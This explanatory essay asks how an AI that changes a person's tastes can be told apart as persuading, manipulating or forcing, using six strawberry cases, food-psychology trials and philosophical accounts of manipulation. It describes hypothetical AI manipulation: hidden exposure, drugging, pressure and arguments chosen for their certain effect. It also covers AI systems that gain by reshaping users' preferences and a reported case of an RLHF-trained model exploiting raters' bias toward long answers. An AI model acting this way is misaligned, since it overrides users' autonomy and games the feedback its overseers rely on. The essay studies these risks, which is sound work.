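# When an AI changes what a person likes: telling persuasion from manipulation and force

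## The strawberries example and the words needed to discuss it

Preference change is a lasting change in what a person wants or likes. Parents, friends, cooks and advertisers have always changed other people's preferences, and AI systems that recommend, advise and converse can now do so too. Philosophers have long asked when one party may legitimately shape what another wants. AI researchers have a more practical worry, because they often build systems to satisfy people's preferences, and a system that can also change those preferences has another way to score well.

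A simple thought experiment illustrates most of the difficulty in telling persuasion from manipulation and force. A person dislikes strawberries. An AI helps her try them several times, and in the end she likes them. This may be harmless, but the story leaves out how the AI went about it. In each of the six versions below, she ends up liking strawberries, but the AI uses a different method.

1. Request. She tells the AI that she would like to enjoy strawberries and asks for help. It draws up a tasting plan, which she follows and can drop whenever she wants.
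2. Open suggestion. She has not asked for anything. The AI raises the idea and gives her true reasons for trying, and she agrees.
3. Hidden exposure. The AI slips small amounts of strawberry into her food without telling her, until she has come to like the flavour.
4. Pressure. The AI nags her and withholds every other dessert until she eats strawberries. After enough of them, she likes them.
5. Direct alteration. The AI changes her sense of taste without asking, say with a drug.
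6. Selected argument. The AI predicts her so well that, out of all the true things anyone could tell her about strawberries, it can pick the sentences certain to win her agreement. She hears them, agrees, tries the fruit and comes to like it.

Most people will see nothing wrong with Case 1 and a great deal wrong with Case 5. Case 6 is the awkward one. On the surface it matches Case 2, with true reasons and then free agreement. Yet the AI knew before it spoke that she would agree, and had she been harder to win over it would simply have picked other sentences. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has a well-known task in which an AI must place two identical strawberries on a plate, but that is a different example, about getting a powerful system to do one narrow job and nothing else.)

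### Preferences, beliefs and behaviour

A preference is a disposition to rank or choose one thing over another. Someone who prefers cherries to strawberries takes the cherries when offered both, and would do the same next week. A taste is a preference based on how something feels or tastes. Some writers define preference by feeling instead of choice. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a proposal to amend the European Union's draft AI law, adopts a definition of preference as any mental process, reflective or automatic, that produces a sense of liking or disliking. The two definitions usually agree about strawberries, but they give different answers when somebody picks the dessert she enjoys less because it is cheaper. She prefers the cheaper dessert by the first definition and the other one by the second.

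A belief is something she takes to be true, such as that strawberries are in season, or that the ones she ate as a child were underripe. The AI can change beliefs like these without changing her taste for strawberries. Behaviour is what she does on a given occasion, and it can also change while her taste stays the same. For example, she may eat a strawberry to be polite to her host and still dislike it.

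Researchers usually measure preferences by what people report (stated preferences) or what they choose (revealed preferences). Both can mislead. Halfway through Case 4, an observer who saw the woman eat strawberries every evening might infer that she prefers them, when the AI has only removed the alternatives.

Still, behaviour can come before preference, as Franklin and Ashton (2022) point out in *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics*. In Case 4, the woman eats the strawberries because there is no other dessert, and comes to like them by eating them. (The six cases assume that repeated tasting changes tastes; whether it does is a matter for experiment.) The order also matters for rules. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* objects that the draft law covered only AI that distorts a person's behaviour, and proposes that it cover the distortion of preferences too. In Case 3, the woman eats her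 ordinary breakfast for weeks, so a regulator who watched only her behaviour would have nothing to record until the new taste was already in place.

An argument does not ordinarily make a disliked flavour pleasant. In Cases 2 and 6, the AI's reasons change what she believes, her new beliefs lead her to agree to some tastings, and the tastings make her like strawberries. So she agrees to a process, and the reasons she hears are reasons for or against starting it. She can check whether those reasons are true and whether they are good ones, but she cannot check her new liking in the same way, because a liking for strawberries cannot be true or false.

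### Coming to like something and finding out that one likes it

Suppose the woman has only eaten pale winter strawberries. The AI finds her a ripe one in June, and she enjoys it at the first bite. She was already disposed to enjoy ripe strawberries but did not know it. Her belief about herself changed, but it would be odd to say that the AI changed her taste. This is an example of preference discovery, which means finding out by trial that one already liked something, as distinct from coming to like it.

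If she would have enjoyed the same berry before the AI did anything, she made a discovery. If she would have pushed it away in the first week but enjoys it in the tenth, her preference changed. Nobody can rerun the first week, so the evidence is indirect. Enjoyment at the first bite suggests discovery, and enjoyment that grows slowly over many tastings suggests change, though slow growth could also mean that the first few berries were bad.

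Whether the AI reveals a liking or creates one affects how much her later satisfaction proves. If the AI helps her discover a liking she already had, her pleasure is good evidence that it served her existing preference. If the AI created the liking, her pleasure shows that the method worked, as it would if the method were a drug. For this reason, all six cases are meant to involve real changes in preference. An AI can also use a wrongful method without changing any preference. If the woman in Case 3 had always liked the flavour and only disliked the seeds, the AI would not have changed her taste, but it would still have fed her something without her knowledge.

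### Persuasion, deception, manipulation and forcing

The six cases share an end state, so the differences between them must lie in the process. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) uses the term "process harm" for harm in the way an influence works, regardless of its outcome.

Persuasion is influence that works by giving a person reasons or experiences she can assess and reject. Case 2 is a straightforward example. Case 1 hardly needs any persuasion, because she already has the goal and the AI supplies the means. But each tasting is still an experience she can assess and reject, since she can spit out the strawberry and end the process.

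Deception means deliberately causing someone to believe something false, or keeping her believing it. In Case 3, the AI may never say anything false, but she thinks her breakfast is the same as always, and the plan depends on her continuing to think so.

Forcing means producing the result regardless of the person's reasons or consent, by threatening her, removing her options or altering her directly. Cases 4 and 5 are both force, but they work differently. In Case 4 the AI leaves her judgment alone and removes some of her alternatives. She could still go without dessert, and if the AI nagged but withheld nothing, many people would call it only a nuisance. In Case 5 the AI leaves every dessert available and changes the person choosing. Usage varies, and *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, an online essay, describes drugs, brain surgery and extreme propaganda alike as ways to manipulate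 people into almost any set of values. But it helps to distinguish drugs from propaganda, because propaganda has to work through what the person thinks.

That leaves manipulation, which is influence that is neither persuasion nor force and that works around or against a person's judgment. Philosophers have proposed several competing tests for it, and even the short definitions differ. According to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), philosophers have often defined manipulation by exclusion, as influence that is neither coercive nor simply rational persuasion. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* describes manipulation as taking advantage of cognitive biases and heuristics (the mental shortcuts people use to decide quickly) to shape people's opinions, and so bypassing rational decision-making. Case 3 counts as manipulation on the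 first definition. It fits the second badly, because the hidden strawberry doesn't involve her reasoning at all and so exploits no bias in it.

Case 3 differs from Case 1 mostly in who is in charge. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) draws on the philosopher Ben Colburn, who argues that subliminal or unconscious means of changing preferences are wrong because they interfere with autonomy, roughly a person's capacity to direct her own life. On this account, induced addiction is unacceptable, while learning and deliberate work on one's own character are fine. Case 1 is work of this kind, done with an assistant. The paper also offers a useful term, "preference-change preferences", for what people want about how their wants may change. The woman might welcome a tasting plan but refuse secret doses in her porridge, even if someone assured her that both would leave her with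 the same liking.

Manipulation does not require lies. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* gives the example of someone who tells a traveller about recent plane crashes to keep her from flying. The crashes happened, but she wrongly concludes that her own flight is dangerous, as the speaker intended. An AI could do the same with strawberries by mentioning a real study of people who eat fruit and live long, knowing that the listener will expect far more from a bowl of strawberries than the study supports.

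Case 6 is harder than the plane case because the AI need not mislead her. Every sentence is true, and we may suppose that everything she infers is true as well. The AI is unusual only in having chosen the sentences for their effect on her. One definition that *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* reports counts any attempt to change attitudes or behaviour without deception or coercion as persuasion, and Case 6 meets it. The definition by exclusion gives no clear answer, because it is unclear whether "simply rational" describes a conversation in which one side has worked out the other's replies beforehand. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a model that has learned a user's values and weak spots would know which arguments convince her, which emotional appeals work best and which framings overcome her resistance.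 It might then slowly move her wishes toward its own ends while appearing to serve them. This warning does not measure the risk, and it groups arguments with emotional appeals. Case 6 involves no emotional appeals, so the remaining question is whether anything in it is still objectionable.

### Why designers need the distinction

All this matters more because many AI systems have goals tied to what people like. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has proposed that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences as fully as possible, that it should start out uncertain what they are, and that its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour (Quanta Magazine, *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem*, 2020). Common training methods also optimise for the satisfaction of human preferences, as a research brief from the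 Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich notes (IEAI, 2026). In one of these methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score a model's outputs, developers build a second model that predicts the scores, and training then pushes the first model toward outputs with high predicted scores.

Suppose a household AI has a garden full of strawberries and a user who wants cherries. It can buy cherries, or it can get her to like strawberries. If its score depends only on whether she likes what she receives, both options work, and the second may be cheaper. The AI then has an influence incentive, meaning that it gains, under its own objective, from changing her preferences instead of serving them. The term describes which actions score well and doesn't imply malice or a wish to control anyone. Formal models quantify this incentive.

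An example from an online forum on AI safety shows how ordinary this could look. A cooking AI makes dinner and learns from its user's feedback. Cake is harder to make than toast, so if the AI finds that it can talk the user into ordering toast, it can stop baking cakes and still get excellent feedback. A second user doubts an exotic recipe but lets the AI cook it and ends up loving the dish. Her preferences may have shifted too, but no sensible designer would want to prevent that. A third user loves pizza but settles for lasagne because the AI never serves pizza or always botches it. Her preferences have not changed, and she would go back to pizza as soon as she could get a decent one. Records of user satisfaction would look much the same in all three cases.

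How much the AI can influence a person's tastes depends on what it can do besides cook. It has little influence if it only presents finished dishes for ranking, but if it chats with the person while they bake together, it can mention which dishes are healthy or popular, and such remarks can sway people.

Training a model on human scores teaches it what sways the people who give them. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who worked on early versions of the method at OpenAI, gives an example in Clearer Thinking's *How can AIs know what we want if we don't even know?* (2024), a podcast interview. The raters liked long answers because they sounded clever. The model learned to use every word its limit allowed and to choose longer words, and much of its apparent quality vanished once the researchers corrected for length. The model exploited a weakness the raters already had without changing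 their preferences, so this case is evidence for something milder than the toast example. But training would equally reward a trick that did change the raters, provided it raised the scores.

*Optimisation in manipulating humans* draws the general conclusion that if an AI must satisfy human preferences and can affect those preferences by changing the humans, we should expect it to change the humans. One remedy discussed in the essay is to define preferences counterfactually, so that the AI serves the preferences people would have had without its interference, though the essay acknowledges that nobody quite knows how to define these. The strawberries example shows part of the difficulty. Without the AI, the woman in Case 1 would have gone on disliking strawberries, so on a simple reading of the remedy her new taste does not count, and the AI gets no credit for help she asked for.

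A blunter remedy would forbid the AI to influence preferences at all. That would rule out Case 1 and the exotic recipe. Worse, no useful system could comply. As *Strengthening the EU AI Act* explains, a system that learns someone's preferences adjusts how it deals with her, which affects what she does and, in turn, what she prefers. Franklin and Ashton say the same of robots that adapt to their users. A recipe assistant that learns she dislikes strawberries and leaves them out of every menu is being considerate, but it also keeps her from tasting them, which might have changed her mind.

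Her tastes change by the same amount in all six cases, so limiting how much the AI may change them would not help either. A rule that permits Case 1 and forbids Case 5 has to depend on how the AI changed her tastes, including what she knew at the time and whether she could have refused.

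## How people come to like a food they disliked

All the strawberry cases except Case 5, which uses a drug, are based on the assumption that someone who keeps tasting a food she dislikes may come to like it. Psychologists have tested this for decades, mostly with small children and vegetables. Repeated tasting does increase liking, but the effect is modest on average and small or absent for some foods.

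### Familiarity and liking

The research began with repeated exposure, which is simpler than eating. Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, proposed that encountering a thing repeatedly is enough to make a person like it more, even without a reward or an explanation. In one experiment, he showed 72 people invented words that he said were Turkish. Each person saw some words 25 times, others 10, 5, 2 or 1 times, and a few not at all. Zajonc varied which words each person saw most often, so that a pleasant-sounding word could not produce the result by itself. He then told people that the words were adjectives and asked them to guess how good each one's meaning was, on a scale from 0 to 6.

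People gave words they had never seen an average rating of 2.56, and words they had seen 25 times an average of 3.61. The results were similar for characters that looked Chinese and for photographs of students' faces, where people rated how much they might like the man. Nobody gave the participants any reason to think well of a word or a face, yet the ratings rose with the logarithm of the number of exposures. The first few exposures therefore produced most of the increase.

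Zajonc asked high-school students in the American Midwest to rate how much they liked ten fruits. The fruits whose names appeared most often in print tended to score highest. He admitted that correlations like this don't show whether exposure causes liking or liking causes exposure. For example, people may grow many roses because they like them.

The experiments avoid that problem, but they don't show whether exposure would work on someone who dislikes strawberries. People first rated the words and faces only slightly below the middle of the scale, and Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect* notes that the effect is most likely when people have no negative attitude to begin with. A woman who pushes strawberries away starts with a stronger dislike, and she has to eat them, which is harder than looking at a photograph.

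### Repeated tasting

In 1982, Leann Birch and Diane Marlin found that two-year-olds came to prefer the unfamiliar foods they had tasted most often. *What kind of exposure reduces children's food neophobia?* (Birch, McPhee and colleagues, 1987) compared tasting new foods with only seeing and smelling them, in children between about two and six. The children then made some choices by looking and others by tasting. The two kinds of choice need separate tests because a child can become more willing to pick up a food without liking its taste any better.

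Children can become more willing to try a food without liking it more. *To Taste or Not to Taste*, a 2025 review, describes an eight-month programme in American preschools that put selected fruits and vegetables on the menu twice a week. The children became more willing than a comparison group to try three of the nine foods (turnip, rutabaga and beet), but they did not like any of the vegetables better than the comparison group did.

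People also come to like unfamiliar foods more easily than foods they dislike. The trial closest to the strawberry story is Wardle and colleagues' *Increasing children's acceptance of vegetables* (2003). The researchers recruited 156 parents of children aged two to six and used a taste test to pick a vegetable that each child disliked. They then randomly assigned the families to three groups. Parents in the first group gave the child a taste of the vegetable every day for 14 days, parents in the second got nutritional advice and a leaflet, and parents in the third got nothing. When the children took the taste test again, those who had tasted the vegetable daily showed the largest gains in how much they liked it, how they ranked it and how much they ate, and they were the only group to improve significantly on all three.

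The comparison groups matter because a food that someone rates badly one day will often get a slightly higher rating the next, just by chance. *Eating Veggies Is Fun!*, a pilot study with 50 participants in Los Angeles, reported that average liking for five disliked vegetables rose from 3.1 to 3.6 out of 5 over four weeks. Over the same weeks, average liking for seven vegetables the participants already enjoyed fell from 4.0 to 3.8. That drop was not significant, but chance alone would tend to raise low scores and lower high ones, so the pilot is weak evidence that tasting the disliked vegetables made people like them more.

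*Repeated exposure and conditioning strategies for increasing vegetable liking and intake* (Appleton, Hemingway and colleagues, 2018) pooled the controlled studies. Across 17 comparisons with 820 participants, repeated tasting raised liking by 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.53), or about 0.6 points on a 9-point scale, and intake by about 10 grams. The gain in liking was nearly as large at the longest follow-up, on average about six weeks after the tasting ended. However, all but 5 of the comparisons had a high risk of bias on at least one criterion, and when the same children ate both a target vegetable and a comparison vegetable, the pooled results showed no difference between the two.

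An average gain of 0.6 points would not make many people who dislike strawberries love them. The effect also varies a good deal from food to food. *A Systematic Review of Methods for Increasing Vegetable Consumption in Early Childhood* describes a study in which repeated tasting worked for cauliflower but failed for Brussels sprouts, possibly because sprouts are so bitter. *Improving Children's Diets by Introducing Fruits and Vegetables in Group-Based Settings* reports another study, in which repeated exposure did not get children to eat more raw broccoli until the researchers added a familiar sauce.

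Repetition can also make people like a food less. *A Food-Based Science, Technology, Engineering, Arts, and Mathematics Learning Program* used the same four familiar vegetables in sixteen activities over ten months. The children's reported liking fell, and their teachers thought they were tired of the vegetables. Adults can tire of a flavour too. *How we learn to like*, a 2025 review, cites a study in which people first preferred strong iced tea to weak, but preferred the weak tea after drinking both repeatedly.

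Hardly any of this research concerns fruit, and little of it concerns adults, so the evidence that an adult could learn to like strawberries comes mostly from babies eating vegetables such as carrots and green beans. The US Department of Agriculture's 2024 review, *What is the relationship between repeated exposure to foods and food acceptance?*, found moderate evidence that repeated tasting makes children aged two to six more accepting of vegetables. For fruit at the same ages, it found no eligible study published between 2000 and May 2023. It found four studies of fruit in children under two, with results similar in direction to those of the vegetable studies. Of the 27 comparisons of vegetable intake that Appleton and colleagues found, two involved adults and 16 involved infants under seven months.

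### Why tasting changes tastes

Zajonc's own explanation began with the idea that animals are wary of new things, but less wary the next time if nothing bad happens. To test this, he measured how well people's skin conducted electricity, a sign of arousal, while they looked at nonsense words. Their reactions shrank with repetition and levelled off after seven or eight exposures. Food researchers call the equivalent process learned safety, in which someone eats a strange food, doesn't get ill, and stops treating it as a risk. *Developing Healthy Food Preferences in Preschool Children Through Taste Exposure* attributes the effect of repeated tasting to both familiarity and learned safety. It says that children usually need eight to ten tastings, and that parents often give up sooner because they take a grimace as a sign of lasting dislike.

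People can also come to like a flavour because of what they eat with it. Someone who always eats strawberries with sugar or cream may come to like the strawberry flavour because she already likes the sweetness, or because her body links the flavour to calories. *How Infants and Young Children Learn About Food* describes an experiment in which 20 children aged two to five ate high-fat and low-fat yogurts in unfamiliar flavours for eight days. The children's preference for the high-fat flavour grew.

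In a less encouraging test from the same review, researchers in Denmark gave 104 toddlers ten servings of artichoke purée, plain for one group, sweetened for another and enriched with calories for a third. The plain group's intake of plain artichoke rose the most, both straight afterwards and six months later. The sweetened group ate more of the sweet version, and the calorie group's intake did not rise. So pairing can teach a child to like the mixture without making them like the plain vegetable much more.

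A familiar flavour may still make people more willing to try a new food. *Pass the ketchup, please* (2000) tested Rozin and Rozin's idea that people accept a strange food more readily when it comes with their own cuisine's usual seasoning. The experimenters familiarised children with a new dip, then offered them familiar and unfamiliar chips. According to the paper's subtitle, familiar flavours made the children more willing to taste new foods.

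Learned safety explains why someone stops avoiding a food, but not why she would then seek it out. The psychologist Paul Rozin studied this question using chilli, because its burn is a pain signal. He found that people who like chilli still feel the burn and have come to enjoy it. In the Mexican village where he worked, children got small amounts of chilli at family meals and saw older people enjoying it, and nobody had to reward them for eating it. Rozin suggested that part of the pleasure comes from knowing that the burn is harmless even though the body reacts as if it were dangerous.

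### Pressure and rewards

*'Finish your soup'* (Galloway, Fiorito and colleagues, 2006) tested a very mild form of pressure, similar to the nagging in Case 4. The researchers served the same preschoolers food under two conditions, once asking them to finish it and once leaving them alone. The children ate significantly more when nobody pressed them. They also made more negative comments about the food under pressure, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society.

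Surveys of parents are consistent with this result but are weaker evidence, because a child's fussiness may well cause the pressure. TIME's *If Your Kids Don't Want to Eat, Don't Sweat It* reports on a survey of 104 British mothers in which those with fussy or slow eaters tended to put more pressure on their children to eat. One of the researchers, Farrow, told Live Science that the effect of persuasion depends on whether the parent wants the child to eat more or to try something new, and that pressing a child to eat more is counterproductive.

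Stronger pressure may cause a longer-lasting dislike. In *"You Will Eat All of That!"* (2002), Batsell and colleagues asked college students about childhood episodes in which someone had forced them to eat a food. Most of those who remembered an episode said they still would not willingly eat the food. This is weak evidence that the forcing caused the aversion, because people remember the worst meals best, adults tend to force children to eat foods the children already hate, and the study had no comparison group of similar children who were not forced.

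Studies of rewards have conflicting results. *The Psychologist* cites a 1992 study by Newman and Taylor in which the rule "if you eat food A, you can have food B" reduced children's liking for food A. That rule is similar to the dessert rule in Case 4. A likely explanation is that the child infers from the offer of a reward that food A must be unpleasant.

Small non-food rewards work much better. *Parent-administered exposure to increase children's vegetable acceptance* tested instructions that researchers posted to families of three-year-old twins. Each child was to taste a disliked vegetable on 14 days and get a sticker for doing so. The odds ratios for intake and liking were both about 12 in favour of the programme, compared with families who received nothing. These are very large effects, but parents supplied the liking scores and were unlikely to be neutral after two weeks of coaxing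 their children to taste the vegetable.

The trial also can't separate the effect of the sticker from that of the tasting. AUSVEG's *Increasing Children's liking for and consumption of vegetables* describes a trial that compared a group that only tasted, a group that tasted in return for stickers and a control group. In its early results, liking rose in all three groups, but more in both tasting groups than in the control group, so the stickers did no obvious harm.

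In the pooled data of Appleton and colleagues, rewards raised intake by about 9 grams more than repeated tasting did. Rewards also had a large advantage in liking in the statistical model that gives big studies more weight, but in the other model there was no clear difference between rewards and other ways of adding something pleasant to the tasting. Three of the seven reward comparisons used control groups without planned tastings, so some of the apparent benefit of rewards may come from tasting.

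The results probably conflict partly because the rewards differed, as did what children had to do to earn them. A dessert makes the food a child has to eat first seem worse by comparison, while a sticker for one small taste mostly gets the child to take a first bite. This would fit both sets of results, but nobody has shown that it is the whole explanation.

### Did the taste change, or was it there already?

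A reward can work without creating a new taste. In *Change Behavior, Motivation Will Follow(?)*, Chapman and Gneezy (2024) give the example of someone who finds the idea of raw fish unappealing but tries sushi and enjoys the first bite. If someone paid her to try it, the payment revealed a preference she already had. One try is enough to reveal such a preference, so they suggest paying people to try ten kinds of exercise in the hope of finding one they enjoy. An acquired taste, however, takes repeated exposure, often despite an initial dislike, so the payment has to continue until the person keeps eating the food without it.

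Chapman and Gneezy leave open whether payment alone can create a taste in someone who has not decided to change. The trials with toddlers partly answer this, since many come to like the vegetable even though few two-year-olds try to change what they like. It is not known whether payment would work on an adult who resists the change.

Even lasting behaviour may not mean that a person has acquired a new taste. Someone may drink coffee every day for the caffeine or the company without enjoying it. Chapman and Gneezy propose a test that imagines a magic button which delivers the outcome without the activity. A person who would press the button and skip the coffee wants what the coffee brings. Someone who likes the taste itself should be happy to drink good decaffeinated coffee alone. Chapman and Gneezy treat habit separately, because a person may keep doing something only because practice has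 made it easy.

An experiment with strawberries could start with a blind tasting of good ripe berries, before anyone has encouraged or paid the participants. The experimenters would keep the people who dislike them, randomly assign half to ten more tastings, and then have everyone rate the same kind of berry again, in private and without a reward. High ratings at the first tasting would suggest discovery. A later rise would count as change only if it was larger in the group with extra tastings. An equal rise in both groups would suggest chance, or that one fair try was enough.

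*Increasing children's acceptance of vegetables* comes fairly close to this design. Each child had tasted the vegetable and disliked it before the daily tastings began, and the tasting group gained more than the others, which is hard to explain as discovery. *Optimising Repeated Exposure*, a 2021 trial with daikon radish, adds some evidence on timing. Children ate more daikon at the fourth and seventh servings than at the first, however far apart the researchers spaced the seven servings. This gradual rise looks like change rather than discovery, although the children may have eaten more because they were less wary, not because they liked it more.

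Even the better experiment would not settle whether to say that the woman's taste had changed or that she had discovered it. Chapman and Gneezy point out that skiing frightens beginners and becomes fun once they can ski, and they count this as discovering a preference that the person lacked the skill to enjoy. Tasting may involve skill too. Perhaps the tenth strawberry is better because the woman has learned to notice the scent behind the acid. Testing whether she has also become better at telling varieties apart would show whether her perception had improved, but not which description to use.

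### Back to the six cases

In these experiments, tastes change mostly without argument. In the trial by Wardle and colleagues, eating a vegetable daily did more to change the children's tastes than nutritional advice did. The advice was the closest thing to an argument in the trial, but it went to the parents, and the children may never have heard it.

In Case 1, the tastings work on the woman much as they would on a two-year-old who could not follow an argument. This is a problem for any test of legitimate influence that accepts only reasons. If every step has to go through her reasoning, the test rules out Case 1 and every cookery class as well. The test works better if it applies only to her decision to start and continue the tastings, because she has reasons for that decision.

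The psychology of taste also does not distinguish Case 1 from Case 3. Both rely on repeated exposure, and hiding the strawberries may not weaken its effect. Simply Psychology reports that the mere exposure effect is strongest when people do not notice the stimulus, although that finding comes from laboratory stimuli, not porridge.

Pressure is easier to detect than a secret change to someone's food. Children eat less and complain more under pressure, and some adults still refuse foods they were once forced to eat. Pressure may therefore not usually lead to liking, as it does for the woman in Case 4. Someone who suspected pressure could offer her the other desserts again and see whether she still chose strawberries. This test would not work in Case 3, because she would choose strawberries freely and enjoy them. An investigator would instead need a record of what the AI put in her breakfast.

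## Philosophical tests for manipulation

Even with a complete record of what the AI did, an investigator would need a test to identify which parts were manipulation, and philosophers disagree about which test to use. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, last revised March 2026) groups most of the proposals into three families, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as a kind of trickery, or as a kind of pressure.

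Whether an influence is manipulative is a separate question from whether it is wrong. An interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she hid a bomb has probably done the right thing. Most philosophers therefore avoid defining manipulation as wrongful influence. A common view is that there is a presumption against manipulation, which other considerations can defeat or outweigh. So if one of the strawberry cases turns out to be manipulation, that counts against what the AI did but doesn't prove it was wrong. The philosophers discussed below did not write about these six cases, so the verdicts are this report's applications of their definitions.

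### Influence that bypasses reason

On the simplest account, a manipulator gets someone to do something without engaging their capacity to deliberate. The usual example is the popular idea of subliminal advertising, in which a hidden message makes a viewer buy a drink they never thought about buying, though real subliminal advertising probably does not work this way. The main argument for this account is that manipulation seems to be the opposite of rational persuasion. Since rational persuasion works through a person's reasoning, it is natural to think that manipulation bypasses it.

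Cases 3 and 5 fit this account well, because neither the hidden strawberries nor the drug involves the woman's judgment. In Cases 2 and 6 she considers reasons and accepts them, and in Case 4 she can weigh eating the strawberries against going without dessert. Case 1 also passes if the test applies to her decision to start and continue, and not to each tasting.

But hardly any everyday manipulation bypasses reason completely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten familiar tactics, including exaggeration, guilt trips, nagging and making someone doubt her own judgment, and none of them stops the target from thinking. A woman whose friend exaggerates how good strawberries are will still deliberate, but with bad information.

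A broader test would count every non-rational influence as manipulation. Joseph Raz comes close to this when he writes that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and perverts the way she makes decisions, forms preferences or adopts goals. But this test is too broad. Gruesome pictures of smokers' lungs and smart clothes at a job interview both work on the emotions, yet few people would call either manipulative. A defender could reply that fitting emotions are part of good reasoning, but she would then have to say which emotional appeals are fitting, which is close to the distinction the test was supposed to provide.

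Other philosophers abandon the bypassing test and look for damage to the person's reasoning. Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, even if it leaves the target's rationality intact. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators exploit a person's ability to respond to reasons, so that she does the wrong thing, or does the right thing for the wrong reason. Both accounts cover the exaggerating friend, but they leave open which reasons count. The woman may have a health reason to eat fruit without knowing it, so a test based on what is good for her can give a different answer from one based on what she believes and cares about.

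### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend a narrower account in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019). They define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. An influence is covert if she is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. This account is appealing because a person who knows that someone is trying to influence her can allow for it, as most people do with a salesman, but she cannot scrutinise an influence she does not notice.

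The account also clearly separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, rejects the account but explains this advantage well, using what he calls the demarcation dilemma. If the influence is in the open and the target goes along with it willingly, it is hard to see what is wrong. If she goes along unwillingly, someone has coerced her. Either way, nothing seems to be left for the word "manipulation" to describe. Requiring the influence to be hidden solves the problem, because a person can then act willingly without knowing what is influencing her.

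Case 3 is hidden influence, though it exploits her ignorance of what is in her breakfast rather than a quirk in how she makes decisions. Case 4 is done openly, so it cannot be manipulation. Case 5 is hidden only if she doesn't know about the drug, and even then the drug acts on her sense of taste rather than her decision-making.

The verdict on Case 6 depends on what has to be hidden. The woman knows that the AI is talking to her and what it wants, but she may not know that it predicted her replies. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has raised this difficulty about hiddenness in general. A government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets does not explain the psychology that makes them work, and it would be strange to call the warnings hidden for that reason. Defenders of the account can answer that smokers understand roughly why the pictures are there. By that standard, the AI's influence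 is hidden unless the woman knows roughly how it chose its sentences. But if everyone came to expect AIs to choose their words this way, Case 6 would stop being manipulation even though the AI had done nothing differently.

The best-known objection is that people also manipulate each other openly. Klenk borrows an example from Anne Barnhill in which Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father thinks the city is dangerous and repeatedly tells her that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels so guilty that she cancels. In an example from Gorin, an employee wants a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic to relapse so that he will get a promotion instead of her. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, and he doesn't hide his motive.

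Defenders of the hidden-influence account reply with the same dilemma. If Janice could have gone to New York anyway, her father merely gave her a bad reason and she accepted it. If she could not have resisted, he coerced her. This is consistent, but it means that guilt trips and nagging are never manipulation when the target can see what is happening, and most people use the word differently. Other philosophers have suggested that only the manipulator's intentions need to be hidden. But that would still not count a teenager's nagging for a phone as manipulation, since her parents know exactly what she wants.

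*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply by Klenk and Hancock, questions the link the account draws between manipulation and autonomy. They argue that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers need evidence before concluding that a manipulative technology has made its users less autonomous.

### Influence that makes someone fall short of an ideal

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that to manipulate someone is to try to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice.

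This account explains why such different tactics seem to belong together. Iago lies to Othello, plants suspicions and makes him jealous, and each tactic gives Othello a faulty state of mind. It also doesn't require secrecy, so it can cover open guilt trips.

Whether the test covers Janice's father depends on whose ideals count. He sincerely believes that she ought to feel guilty. Noggle's 1996 version uses the influencer's own standards, so on that version the father did not manipulate her. Jason Hanna and others use an objective standard, under which he did manipulate her if her guilt was out of proportion. The choice of standard also matters for AI. Suppose a system trained on bad nutrition advice tells the woman that strawberries prevent colds, and nothing in the system marks the claim as false. She ends up with a false belief, but on Noggle's version nobody has manipulated her.

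Noggle's test, like any test based on faulty states of mind, can miss a bad way of producing a harmless taste. In Case 5, the woman's new liking does not fall short of any ideal, because people who like strawberries are not making a mistake. If the AI tells her about the drug afterwards, she need not have any false beliefs either. The test then would not count this case as manipulation, although most people would call it the worst of the six. It does count Case 3 as manipulation, but only because she has a false belief about her breakfast.

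In Case 6, the AI passes the test if the woman ends up with true beliefs and gives each fact roughly the weight it deserves. An AI that talks about summer desserts but leaves out the rash she got last time does not pass. Barnhill adds that manipulation typically makes someone fall short in ways that are against her interests. By that standard, Case 3 might not count as manipulation, since fruit is good for her. But people disagree about whether well-meant nudges are manipulative even when they agree the nudges are beneficial, so a benefit to the target does not seem to settle the question.

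Pressure is the most serious counterexample. Someone who gives in to nagging or emotional blackmail may see her situation accurately and feel nothing inappropriate. The woman in Case 4 knows that she will get no other dessert until she eats the strawberries. Noggle replied in 2025 with a broader account, on which manipulation works by inducing a mistake of any kind. He argues that pressure makes people act akratically, that is, against their own better judgment. On this view, Case 4 is manipulation if she thinks she should hold out and gives in anyway, but not if she thinks the strawberries are worth eating for some peace. This is the weakest part of the reply, because people often give in to emotional blackmail after sensibly deciding that the friendship matters more.

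### Influence indifferent to reasons

Klenk's own proposal is that a manipulator chooses a method without caring whether it reveals reasons for the target to think, feel or act as the manipulator wants. Klenk first called this carelessness. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he explains that he now calls it indifference because "carelessness" made readers think of lazy people, while many manipulators plan with great care. He compares manipulators to people who share fake news to show which group they belong to, rather than for what the story reveals about the world.

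The proposal works equally well for open and hidden influence, so it needs no special rule for guilt trips. In 1995, Claudia Mills made the related point that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason may serve them as well as a good one.

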